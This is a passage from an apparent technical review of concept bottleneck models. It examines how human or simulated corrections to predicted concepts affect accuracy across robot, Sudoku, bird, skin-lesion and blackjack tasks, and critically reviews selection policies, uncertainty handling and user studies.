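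Skirzyński and colleagues found similar harm on real images. They trained label-free CBMs on the skin lesions of Derm7pt and on 25 species from CUB, then replaced the predicted concept values with the annotators' values. On Derm7pt, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, though correcting all seven brought it back to 68.8%. On CUB, correcting up to ten concepts barely changed accuracy, but correcting all of them lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5%. The uncorrected label-free model was still more accurate on CUB than a CBM trained on the annotators' concepts, even when all of that CBM's concepts were corrected (70.6%). The CUB results come from a single run.

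### A language model as the source of corrections

Replacing the oracle with a language model seems like an easy way to make the test more realistic. Skirzyński and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and gave it a sharper image than the CBM (224 pixels wide instead of 32). It answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, the same as the simulated expert.

On the true concepts and those listed from a sample, the CBM recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections when the simulated expert supplied the answers, but only 11% when the language model did. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model's were concentrated on knees, where it was right half the time, no better than guessing. Knees also needed correcting most often, because the CBM couldn't recognise them either.

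To confirm this, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers about knees and left everything else alone. These are the results with the true concepts, where the CBM's accuracy before correction was 84.5%:

| Source of the answers | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
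| Simulated expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

Swapping this one concept swapped the results, whereas swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With the true concepts, the CBM did slightly worse with the language model's corrections than with no corrections, so the 11% came from the other concept set.

How much an intervener helps therefore depends on whether it is right where the model is wrong, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that. The simulated expert has a related weakness, because its errors are unrelated to how hard a feature is to see. Real people tend to make more mistakes on blurred or ambiguous features, which models often get wrong too. The language model may be a more realistic stand-in in that respect, although the 11% describes one small model on one task, and a model that could see knees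 would do much better.

### A constraint that removes the benefit

Designers sometimes restrict the weights in a label predictor to match their knowledge of the subject. For example, a doctor might require that a symptom never count as evidence against a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a mistaken restriction by requiring that knees never count against a robot being a Glorp. A designer could plausibly make this mistake because both types of robot often have knees. The true weight is negative, so the closest allowed value is zero, and knees have no effect on the model's prediction.

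Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, which a designer would probably accept. Even before any correction, the restricted model was more accurate than the original on new robots. The original model, unlike the restricted one, relied on its guesses about knees, which were no better than chance.

The restricted model fell clearly behind the original only when concepts were corrected. Correcting every concept improved the original model by about 8 points and the restricted one by 1 or 2. Someone who compared only their uncorrected accuracy would choose the restricted model, which users can hardly improve.

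### When one type is rare

The architecture can also block corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with a simpler rule, under which a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. A model that always answers "Glorp" is then right 87.5% of the time, even though it misses every Drent. The oracle corrected the true concepts, and the results are averages over four runs.

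| Model | No correction | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

The ProbCBM was the most accurate model before correction, but only because it classified every robot as a Glorp, and a few corrections did not change this. When a user edits a concept, the model substitutes a stored vector for "present" or "absent". It learned these vectors by matching them to its concept predictor. For two of the three concepts in the rule, the predictor did no better than chance, so the "present" and "absent" vectors for each were nearly identical and editing either concept changed almost nothing.

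The CBM and the CEM learn to predict the label from the same kind of value that an edit supplies, so they can use a correction even for a concept they can't recognise. The first edit made the ECBM stop using the image, so its predictions got worse. They recovered once the oracle had corrected every concept.

### Sudoku and the cost of checking

In the robot task, making a correction takes no work. Skirzyński and colleagues built a second task to measure the work involved. In this task, a model checks whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. The task has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 block, and each is true if that group contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true.

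The model labels a board only when it is confident enough, using a threshold set to make 99% of its answers correct. It defers the other boards to a person, again simulated by an oracle, who checks one concept at a time until the model is confident or the allowed number of checks runs out. The measure of success is

WorkSaved = (share of boards the model labels) − (average share of the 27 concepts checked per board)

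Suppose the model labels 160 of 200 boards by itself, for a WorkSaved of 80%. The person then checks three concepts on each of the other 40, which allows the model to label eight more. It now labels 84% of the boards, and the 120 checks are 2.2% of the 5,400 possible ones, so WorkSaved rises to 81.8%. If the person instead checks all 27 concepts on those 40 boards and the model labels 16 more, it labels 88%, but the checks cost 20% and WorkSaved falls to 68%. (These figures are invented.)

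The table gives the measured WorkSaved for clear images (50 pixels per cell) and blurred ones (10 pixels per cell).

| Model | Clear, no checks | Clear, up to three | Clear, all | Blurred, no checks | Blurred, up to three | Blurred, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
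| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |
| Black box | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |

All four concept models saved far more work than the black box, which was rarely confident enough to answer. On clear images, up to three checks per deferred board helped every model. Allowing more checks reduced the average saving for the CBM and the ECBM, but results varied so much between runs that the size of these reductions is uncertain. The reductions also depended on the 99% accuracy target, since at targets of 90% and 95%, checking every concept saved at least as much work as checking three.

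The CBM judged 97.5% of the constraints correctly on clear images and 92.3% on blurred ones. Each board has 27 constraints, so these small error rates added up, and the CBM misjudged at least one constraint on 25% of the clear boards and 59% of the blurred ones.

More checks can save less work because the label predictor doesn't always use the answers. On clear images, 42% of the boards that the CBM deferred stayed deferred even with the true values of all 27 concepts. Its logistic regression had learned to add up evidence but had not fully learned that a single violation makes a board invalid. It gave boards with two violated constraints an 89% chance of being valid. The CEM came closer to the real rule, and only 12% of its deferred boards stayed deferred, which explains why it kept gaining from extra checks.

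WorkSaved overcounts the work in these cases. It includes all 27 checks and still counts the board as unlabelled, as if someone had to review it again from the beginning. But a person who had checked every row, column and block would already know the answer, and one who had found a repeated digit could stop there.

Because the rule for a valid board is known, a designer can write it into the label predictor instead of training one. Skirzyński and colleagues did this to test the effect of wrong training labels. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the CBM with the written rule was unaffected, while the CBM with a learned label predictor lost about five points of accuracy and the black box lost about twenty. The written rule would also solve the problem of deferred boards, because it gives a definite answer as soon as a check finds a violation.

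## Which concepts to check, and what happens when the person is wrong

Checking every concept in the standard bird task, CUB, means checking 112 values per photograph. Shin and colleagues estimated from CUB's annotation times that a crowdworker spends about 0.7 seconds on each value. At that rate, one photograph takes 78 seconds and a thousand take nearly 22 hours, while the concept predictor takes about 0.02 seconds per photograph. Most users will therefore check only a few concepts, and the gain from editing depends on which ones they check and how often they are right.

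### Scoring the concepts

A selection policy scores every unchecked concept, and the person checks the one with the highest score. Shin and colleagues compared six policies. In the table, ĉ_i is the predicted probability of concept i, and ŷ is the model's current label probabilities. ŷ_1 and ŷ_0 are the label probabilities after an edit that sets concept i to 1 or 0. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities p are from q.

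| Policy | Score of concept i |
|---|---|
| Random | A random number |
| Most uncertain | H(ĉ_i), which is highest at ĉ_i = 0.5 |
| Largest contribution | ĉ_i times the sensitivity of the label scores to it, summed over labels |
| Largest expected change in the label | (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ_0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ_1 ‖ ŷ) |
| Largest expected fall in label uncertainty | H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉ_i) · H(ŷ_0) − ĉ_i · H(ŷ_1) |
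| Largest concept error | Distance between ĉ_i and the recorded value |

In the sparrow example, the model predicted 0.2 for "striped chest" and 0.1 for "crested head". The stripes rank first under both the uncertainty score (0.50 against 0.33) and expected change (0.14 against 0.02). If the model had a third concept, "grey legs", with a prediction of 0.5 and a tiny weight, the two policies would rank the concepts differently. The uncertainty policy would rank the legs first, although the person's answer could hardly affect the label.

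On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections per photograph with random selection and 12 with the uncertainty rule. On the skin images of SkinCon, expected change worked best, but its advantage over random selection was smaller. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a later study of noisy concept labels, still uses the random, uncertainty and contribution rules in its main comparison.

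The drop from 43 to 12 overstates the saving for a real user. When the oracle corrected whole groups of concepts, random selection needed 11 of the 28 groups and the uncertainty policy needed 7. Both results also depend on the species-level labels. With CUB's original annotations, neither policy reduced the error, and even the policy that always corrected the largest concept error began to make predictions worse after about ten corrections.

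The practical policies can also overlook the model's confident mistakes, because they rely on its own probabilities. If the model gave "striped chest" a probability of 0 for a plainly striped bird, the uncertainty, contribution and both expected-effect scores would be 0, and the user would check the stripes last. Ranking by concept error finds such mistakes first and did exceptionally well in the tests, but it needs the recorded answers. A user who can see the whole concept list might notice the missing stripes without any policy, so an interface that shows only the selected concepts could hide the most obvious mistakes.

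### Asking the user one question at a time

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty with two other considerations. Their policy, CooP, chooses the concept with the highest value of

α · (uncertainty of the concept) + β · (influence on the label) − γ · (cost of asking)

They tuned the three weights on a validation set. For chest X-rays, they consulted domain experts and set the cost of a concept at 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard it is to judge.

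The paper compared CooP with random selection, the best fixed order for all images, and a "Skyline" policy. Skyline uses the true label to pick whichever correction helps most at each step, which approximates the best possible choice in hindsight. CooP outperformed random selection and the fixed order on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. With five questions, the abstract reports a gain of 5–10% over competitive methods, while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. Skyline still performed noticeably better than CooP.

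The influence term can understate how much a concept matters. It averages the label probability over the possible answers before taking the distance from the current probability, so a possible rise and a possible fall can cancel out. In the sparrow example, it gives 0.002 for the stripes and 0.015 for the crest, even though only the stripes could change the predicted species. Still, combining influence with uncertainty did better on CUB than using either alone.

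Chauhan and colleagues ran no user study, which they considered out of scope, and took every answer from the recorded labels. In their own example of good questions, CooP selected the colour under a bird's tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which were closed. The fixed order selected the bill and the wing colour, which the model could already infer from the picture. The species-level labels contain the answers to CooP's questions, but a person looking at the same photograph would have to guess. A policy that selects concepts the model is uncertain about will often pick features that nobody can see.

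### Getting more from each check

Other researchers have changed the model so that each answer has more effect. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that updates the remaining concepts after an edit. If the user confirms a white wing, the network may raise the probability of a white belly, because the two often occur together. It never overwrites a value the user supplied. The policy then uses the updated values to pick the next concept, which avoids questions whose answers the user has already implied.

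*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the label predictor with a sum of shallow decision trees. The method, FIGS-BD, rounds the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 and trains the trees to imitate the original label predictor. Each path through a tree tests at most three concepts and contributes to the score of each class. For each photograph, the method ranks the paths by how much their contributions differ between classes, and the user checks the concepts on the top path.

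The table compares the number of checks needed to reach the same result. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which the backgrounds change between training and testing.

| Change | Target | Checks before | Checks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain first, instead of random | Half the error on CUB | 43 concepts | 12 concepts |
| The same, by concept group | Half the error on CUB | 11 groups | 7 groups |
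| Realignment | 93.9% accuracy on CUB | About 24 groups | About 16 groups |
| Realignment | 98% accuracy on AwA2 | 19 concepts | 12 concepts |
| Tree-based predictor and ranking | Equal accuracy on TravelingBirds | 30 paths | 7 paths |

Realignment saved about a third of the checks when measured by label accuracy. The saving of over 70% that Singhi and colleagues report is for concept error on AwA2. Realignment also carries a risk that their oracle tests could not detect. If the user is wrong about the wing, the network will spread the mistake to the belly. Even with a careful user, the network may change an unusual bird's correct values towards a more common combination.

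Before any corrections, the trees are less accurate than the linear predictor they imitate (75.9% compared with 79.8% on CUB). They overtook it after the oracle corrected three paths, or up to nine concepts, on CUB and one path on TravelingBirds. Part of this advantage comes from the form of the edit, since the trees receive 0s and 1s while the linear predictor receives stand-in values from the training data. However, the tree-based ranking also beat a ranking by linear weights when both were used with the same linear predictor.

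Shen and colleagues also tested their ranking on a small set of misclassified news articles and restaurant reviews. Three PhD students read the texts and labelled their concepts. Labels from people who have read the texts are rare in this literature. The tree-based ranking needed fewer rounds to turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the ranking by linear weights did worse than random. But because every text started out misclassified, the test could not detect corrections that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

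Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, order the concepts once, before training. The first is the concept that gives the most information about the label. Each later choice maximises

I(c_i; y) − average of I(c_i; c_j) over the concepts c_j already chosen

The second term penalises repetition. After "red breast", for example, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so a concept about beak shape may come next. The model then learns separate label predictors for the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on. A user corrects the first batch and moves to a larger one only if the answer is still wrong.

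According to the paper's abstract, this reduces the expected number of checks from order K, where K is the number of concepts, to order log K. The proof assumes that each level has r times as many concepts as the last, and that the chance of needing a level shrinks by a factor γ each time. The expected number of checks is logarithmic in K only if γ = 1/r. It stays constant as K grows if γ is smaller, and grows as K^(1 + log_r γ) if γ is larger. If levels double in size, logarithmic growth requires γ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues report a fitted γ of 0.9636 on CUB. If that value describes doubling levels, the exponent is 0.95, which is hardly better than checking every concept.

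The calculation also assumes that the user stops as soon as the prediction is right, but someone who needs the model's help to name the bird can't tell when it is right.

Edits in plain language also save effort because one sentence can change several concepts. In an example from *Chat-CBM*, the model mistakes a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet. The user writes that the eye is white and the bill orange-red, and the language model that predicts the label revises its answer. The user could instead mention a feature that is not on the concept list, such as a forward-curving feather on the head, or tell the model to compare all the concepts before answering.

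On datasets without concept labels, the edited model overtook fully trained conventional models within five edits. However, a second language model stood in for the user and used the true class to choose its edits. As with the inserted captions discussed earlier, the choice of edit could reveal the answer, so the result doesn't show that a person would need only five edits.

### When overriding the model helps

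So far the corrections have nearly always been right. Suppose instead that a person gives a yes-or-no answer about one concept, and that this answer replaces the model's. On the cases edited, let h be the share that the person gets right and m the share that the model gets right. When the two agree, the edit leaves the yes-or-no value unchanged. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

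change in concept accuracy = P(only the person is right) − P(only the model is right) = h − m

The second equality holds because the cases that both get right count equally towards h and m. Overriding therefore improves the concept only if h > m.

Take a person who is right 80% of the time and two concept detectors, one right 60% of the time and the other 95%. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 100 photographs give these results:

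| Detector | Disagreements | Person right | Detector right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate | 44 | 32 | 12 | 60% | 80% |
| 95% accurate | 23 | 4 | 19 | 95% | 80% |

The same person raises the weak detector's accuracy by 20 points and lowers the strong one's by 15. The assumption that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's affects only the counts of disagreements.

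The person and the detector should be compared on the cases edited, because either may be less accurate there than overall. Suppose all five of the strong detector's mistakes fall among ten doubtful photographs, so it is right on half of them, and the person edits only those ten. If the person is right on eight, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. If the photographs are doubtful because the feature is out of sight, the person may get only four right, and accuracy falls to 94%. A good selection policy should therefore account for where the person is strong as well as where the model is weak. The robot task could not test this because its simulated expert was equally accurate on every concept.

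CUB is a difficult case for human editors. Koh and colleagues' models matched the species-level labels on about 97% of concept values, while crowdworkers matched them on only about 82%. By this measure, replacing every prediction with a crowdworker's answer would make the concepts much worse. The measure favours the models because they were trained on the same labels, but most published intervention curves use it.

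A plain override wastes the information in the model's estimate. Suppose the strong detector gives stripes a probability of 0.95 and the person who is right 80% of the time says there are none. If their mistakes are unrelated, combining the two lowers the odds of stripes from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 0.83. With the weak detector at 0.6, the same answer lowers the probability to 0.27. A standard edit would enter 0 in both cases, whereas the combined estimate favors the person's answer only when the person is more reliable than the detector.

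### People who are unsure

People can often tell when they are guessing, so an interface could let them enter a probability. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tested how well CBMs and CEMs handle such answers.

They first simulated uncertainty with a dataset called UMNIST, in which each example consists of ten handwritten digits, all zeros or ones. The concepts say which digits are ones, and the label is the number of ones. A setting δ controls the amount of uncertainty. The concept value for a one is a random number between 1 − δ and 1, and the value for a zero is between 0 and δ. They also blended each digit with an image of the other digit in the same proportion, so that the image is as ambiguous as the concept value.

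Models trained on plain 0s and 1s gained much less from uncertain corrections, even when the uncertainty was low, and the loss was particularly sharp for CEMs at δ = 0.6. The losses at low uncertainty arose because the models had never learned what to do with a value such as 0.7. Mistaken answers can't explain them, since at δ = 0.4 every true 1 has a value of at least 0.6 and every true 0 has a value of at most 0.4, so rounding would always recover the truth. When the concept list covered only half the digits, corrections lowered the CBM's accuracy, and uncertainty lowered it further.

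Training on softened concept labels restored some of the benefit. Models trained at δ = 0.2 or 0.4 performed better with answers at 0.4 or 0.6, but too much softening in training made performance worse.

Collins and colleagues found similar results on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, when they softened the 13 concepts artificially. The dataset also marks about 5% of its annotations as uncertain. Corrections worked clearly better when these were entered as a value above 0 than when they were entered as 0, the value for an absent finding.

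Real answers are harder to translate into numbers. CUB's original annotators marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the results sometimes changed a lot depending on what probability the researchers assigned to "probably". The researchers also had to decide which options the doubt applied to. An annotator who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't round. Spreading the doubt over every shape made the corrections considerably less useful.

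To avoid such guesswork, the team built an interface called UElic. It shows a photograph and one group of concepts, such as the possible back colours. The participant selects the plausible options and drags a bar for each to show its probability. The team recruited 89 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and each annotated all 28 concept groups for two birds. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 annotated groups. About half of the photographs were chosen because several models had misclassified them, and help matters most in such cases.

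Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants gave likely options too much probability and unlikely ones too little. They favoured 0 and 100, perhaps to save effort, and often left the bar at 50, its starting position. The "correct" answers were averages over each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an individual bird.

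The models handled these answers badly. Even with the Skyline policy, which was given the true species and everyone's answers in advance, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the last answers were added. The answers this policy tended to leave until the end included those about the colour of the upper parts. Training on CUB's original uncertainty marks recovered only part of the loss.

CUB-S shows what people answer when asked about every concept. The participants never saw a model's predictions, so it doesn't show which values they would have chosen to change. The randomised studies described later address that question.

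Some concepts may also be poor choices for any user. Collins and colleagues cite Ramaswamy and colleagues' criticism that concept-based models use bloated and hard-to-learn concept definitions. The usual way to shorten a long list is to drop rare concepts, but this may omit what people actually see. The CUB-S participants gave substantial probability to attributes that the standard 112-concept version of CUB leaves out.

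### Learning when to ask

The model in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) learns when to defer a concept to a fallible person. Each concept predictor has an extra "defer" output, and when that output scores highest, the system uses the person's answer. The label predictor can also defer, in which case the person names the species.

A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and each deferral costs an additional λ. With h and m now standing for the chance that the person or the model is right in a particular case, the expected costs are

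model answers: 1 − m

person answers: λ + (1 − h)

Deferring has a lower expected loss when h − m > λ. This is the condition for a helpful override, h > m, with a penalty λ added for the person's time. At λ = 0.1, the model should defer to the person who is 80% accurate when the detector is 60% accurate, but not when it is 95% accurate. The model learns where the condition holds from training examples that include the person's own answers. Unlike the uncertainty policy, it can therefore learn not to defer an uncertain concept when the person also tends to get it wrong.

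The researchers tested this on a set of small photographs in ten classes with 16 concepts, which were too few to separate some classes, such as deer and cat. The person's class labels were real human annotations, but the concept answers came from an oracle. With λ = 0, the full system was 98.4% accurate and still classified 82% of the photographs itself. A version that could defer only concepts reached 90.7%, and one that could defer only the final label reached 91.9%. At λ = 0.5, where the penalty for deferring was too high, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary CBM.

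On CUB, the person's answers about concepts were simulated from the annotators' recorded uncertainty and could be wrong, but their answers about species were always right. At low values of λ, the system deferred almost every species decision to this person, so its near-perfect accuracy there means little. At higher values, letting the system defer concepts did not significantly improve species accuracy. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts has no advantage when the person may be wrong about them. The h > m condition predicts this result for a person who is no better than the detectors.

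A person's answers can still help in individual cases. For one photograph of a sparrow, the system deferred five of the 112 concepts to the person, including the underparts, which grass partly covered, and the back, which was hardly visible. Some of the person's answers were wrong, but the system predicted the right species, which it would not have done without those answers.

The method assumes a single expert and applies the same penalty λ for a concept as for a species, although a concept should usually be easier to judge. It also needs a record of that expert's past answers, which a new user does not have. The wide variation among the CUB-S participants suggests that another person's record would be a poor substitute.

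## The first user studies, from recommender profiles to dermatology

Before 2025, several teams had asked people to remove concepts from a whole model, adjust a profile of their own interests, or choose which part of a picture a classifier should use. These tasks all differ from correcting one concept for one case. Furby and colleagues then ran what they describe as the first human studies of people and CBMs working together on a task.

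### Removing concepts from a whole model

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) asked people to repair models that had learned misleading associations. In one of nine tasks, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs did not. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the class and chose which to remove. Removing a concept set its weight for that class to 0.

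This kind of edit changes the label predictor f for every later photograph, whereas correcting a concept changes one value for one photograph and leaves f unchanged. Correcting a concept also requires judging what a particular image shows, while anyone can tell that a keyboard doesn't need a cat without looking at a test image.

Thirty volunteers took part in the study, which was aimed at machine learning practitioners and researchers. They removed an average of 3.65 concepts per task, in about 34 seconds. They learned how accurate the models were only after finishing all nine tasks. Every participant improved accuracy on average across the tasks, although only eight improved it in all nine.

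In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that participants made the models worse. The table compares the participants with two automatic methods that remove the same number of concepts. Random pruning picks the concepts by chance, and greedy pruning uses the test images to find the concept whose removal helps most at each step.

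| Study | Unedited | Random pruning | Participants | Greedy pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Replication | 82.2% | 74.1% | 73.3% | 74.7% |

In the replication, even greedy pruning lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, so the participants had little chance of improving it. Random and greedy pruning differed by only 0.6 points, so it hardly mattered which concepts the participants chose. The models probably had few flaws that pruning could fix. They were 20 points more accurate before pruning than the original models, and in a separate test, removing the concept known to be misleading changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, compared with 3 points in the original paper. The replication is therefore weak evidence of how well people choose concepts to remove, but Furby and colleagues cite it as if it had confirmed the original result.

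### Editing a recommender profile

*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents LACE, a recommender modelled on CBMs. It takes a set of research papers linked to a user's interests, describes those interests with short phrases such as "passage retrieval", and ranks new papers using a vector computed for each phrase. Users can add, delete or rename phrases, and choose which ones the system should focus on or exclude.

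Twenty computer science researchers used LACE and a comparison system for 20 to 25 minutes each, saving any papers they wanted to read. The comparison system had no concepts, so users could tune it only by selecting or excluding papers from the starting set. The table shows how well each system ranked the saved papers, on a scale from 0 to 100. MRR depends on how high the first saved paper appears, and NDCG depends on how high saved papers appear among the first 5 or 20 results.

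| Measure | LACE, before tuning | LACE, after | Comparison, before tuning | Comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 70.8 | 90.0 | 67.0 | 85.4 |
| NDCG@5 | 50.9 | 74.8 | 48.3 | 67.5 |
| NDCG@20 | 71.7 | 86.2 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

LACE's scores rose by 20–47% and the comparison system's by 18–40%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement may therefore come from giving the recommender any feedback at all, although Furby and colleagues cite LACE's result as encouraging for CBMs.

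The reported gain also excludes the step most like correcting a concept. Participants fixed their profiles before seeing the first recommendations, deleting about five phrases and adding one on average, so the "before" scores already include those corrections. Afterwards, the study mostly measured users choosing which interests to focus on or exclude, which they did 7.2 times on average, compared with 0.68 further additions.

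Users of a recommender also have an advantage over doctors, because they are the best judges of their own interests. They are therefore nearly always right more often than the model, which is the condition for an override to help. *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), later work on editable profiles, gave up this advantage to keep its study short. Two computer science annotators judged 45 queries with profiles that were not their own. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender in which a user's edits to a written profile take lasting precedence.

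### Telling a model where to look

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested a different kind of edit. Its bird classifier divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and compares the squares with those of training photographs. Users could choose which squares it compared, and it then made a new prediction. A user could direct the model to the beak but could not tell it what the beak looks like.

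Eighteen machine learning experts, mostly graduate students, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept or reject the model's original prediction, which was right for half of the photographs in the pool. The experts were right 72.7% of the time with a fixed explanation and 73.6% of the time when they could steer the model. (Furby and colleagues swap these two figures.) The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a gain of several percentage points.

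When people could steer, their decisions depended on whether the prediction changed:

| Original prediction | After steering | Participants who accepted the original prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47.5% |
| Wrong | Changed to other wrong answers | 37.9% |
| Wrong | Became right | 34.6% |

Participants seem to have treated a stable prediction as a sign that it was right. When the prediction changed, acceptance was 16 points lower if the original prediction was right and 10 to 13 points lower if it was wrong. Steering made people doubt good predictions at least as much as bad ones, which may be why it didn't help overall. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two other reasons: the birds were already centred and easy to see, so the model rarely needed directions, and the classifier was often too weak to reach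 the right answer even with directions.

### Dermatologists editing concepts

Furby and colleagues tested the kind of edit that CBMs were designed for. The 12 participants in their expert study were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten photographs from SkinCon as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth.

The model estimated 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used them to predict whether the growth was malignant. It was 88.5% accurate on its full test set but classified seven of the ten study photographs correctly. Every participant had a slider from 0 to 1 for each concept, and moving a slider updated the predicted label. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps.

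Seven of the 12 participants made 93 edits, spread over 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Two people made nearly 60 of the edits. The edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts but did not make the model's labels more accurate. Label accuracy was close to its starting level after one to three edits and tended to fall with more.

Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's label. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relies on different concepts from those that people consider important. That is plausible, but the data allow at least three other explanations:

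- **Small edits.** Only 44 edits moved a concept across 0.5, the line between absent and present. The other 49 changed the strength of a prediction without reversing it.
- **Exploration.** By Furby and colleagues' own rule, nearly half of the edits were attempts to explore the model or express doubt, and participants undid 11 edits.
- **Incomplete concepts.** If the concepts don't determine the diagnosis, even perfect edits can't fix every mistake. That seems likely for SkinCon, where Shin and colleagues' model still made many errors with every concept corrected.

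An oracle test on the same photographs would help separate these explanations. If using the recorded concept values also failed to improve the labels, the problem would be in the model or its concept list. If it did improve them, the problem would be in which concepts the doctors edited or what values they chose.

The sliders make the edits harder to interpret. Most of these concepts are either present or absent, so moving "scale" from 0.2 to 0.4 could mean that the doctor is less sure it is absent, that she sees a little of it, or that she wants to see how the prediction changes. The label predictor may also handle such in-between values badly, as Collins and colleagues' models did.

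### Did the dermatologists make better diagnoses?

The dermatologists' final diagnoses were correct 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model alone. This doesn't show that the model helped them, because no one diagnosed the photographs without it. The study also had no group that could see the concepts but not edit them, so it can't separate the effect of editing concepts from that of seeing them.

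| Participants | Number of people | Correct diagnoses | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited at least once | 7 | 55 of 70 | 78.6% |
| Never edited | 5 | 39 of 50 | 78.0% |
| Sliders only | 6 | 45 of 60 | 75.0% |
| Sliders and saliency maps | 6 | 49 of 60 | 81.7% |

The participants who edited did 0.6 points better than those who didn't (p = 0.46). One more correct diagnosis among the five who never edited would have put them ahead. The groups with and without saliency maps differed by four diagnoses (p = 0.09). The group with saliency maps made only 11 of the 93 edits. Furby and colleagues think the maps gave these participants enough insight into the model, but with six people in each group, a few people's habits could explain the difference.

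The task was also easier than diagnosis in a clinic, in that participants chose between just two conditions, which Furby and colleagues selected because they look clearly different. But having only one photograph of each case and no patient history made it harder.

### Blackjack players

The second study was larger and had groups without sliders. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game alone and the other 14 with a model that suggested whether to take another card, stop, or surrender the hand for a smaller loss. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

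There were two models. One was trained on the same style of playing cards that participants used. The other was trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, which made it less accurate:

| Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Inaccurate | 96.4% | 81.3% |

The paper's results section mistakenly lists the concept accuracies as label accuracies, which makes the inaccurate model look much better at choosing moves than it was.

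The study tested each of its two models with four forms of support, making eight groups with an average of 13 people each. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them, making 243 edits. Only 29 of those edits changed the suggested move.

As in the expert study, improving the concepts did not reliably improve the labels. With the inaccurate model, edits mostly improved the concepts and either improved the suggested moves or left their accuracy unchanged. With the accurate model, edits made the suggestions worse, as one would expect when nearly every concept is already right. Furby and colleagues classed 73 of the 84 edits to this model as feature adjustments, so most were probably not attempts to fix a mistake.

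Players did seem to notice when concepts were wrong. They made fewer edits over time when the model's concepts were right, but kept making about two per case when the concepts were wrong. Bogani and colleagues later found a similar tendency in their randomised study.

### Seeing concepts and editing them

The next table gives the accuracy of the players' own moves, averaged over the people in each group.

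| Support | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts shown | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts and sliders, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps, edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |
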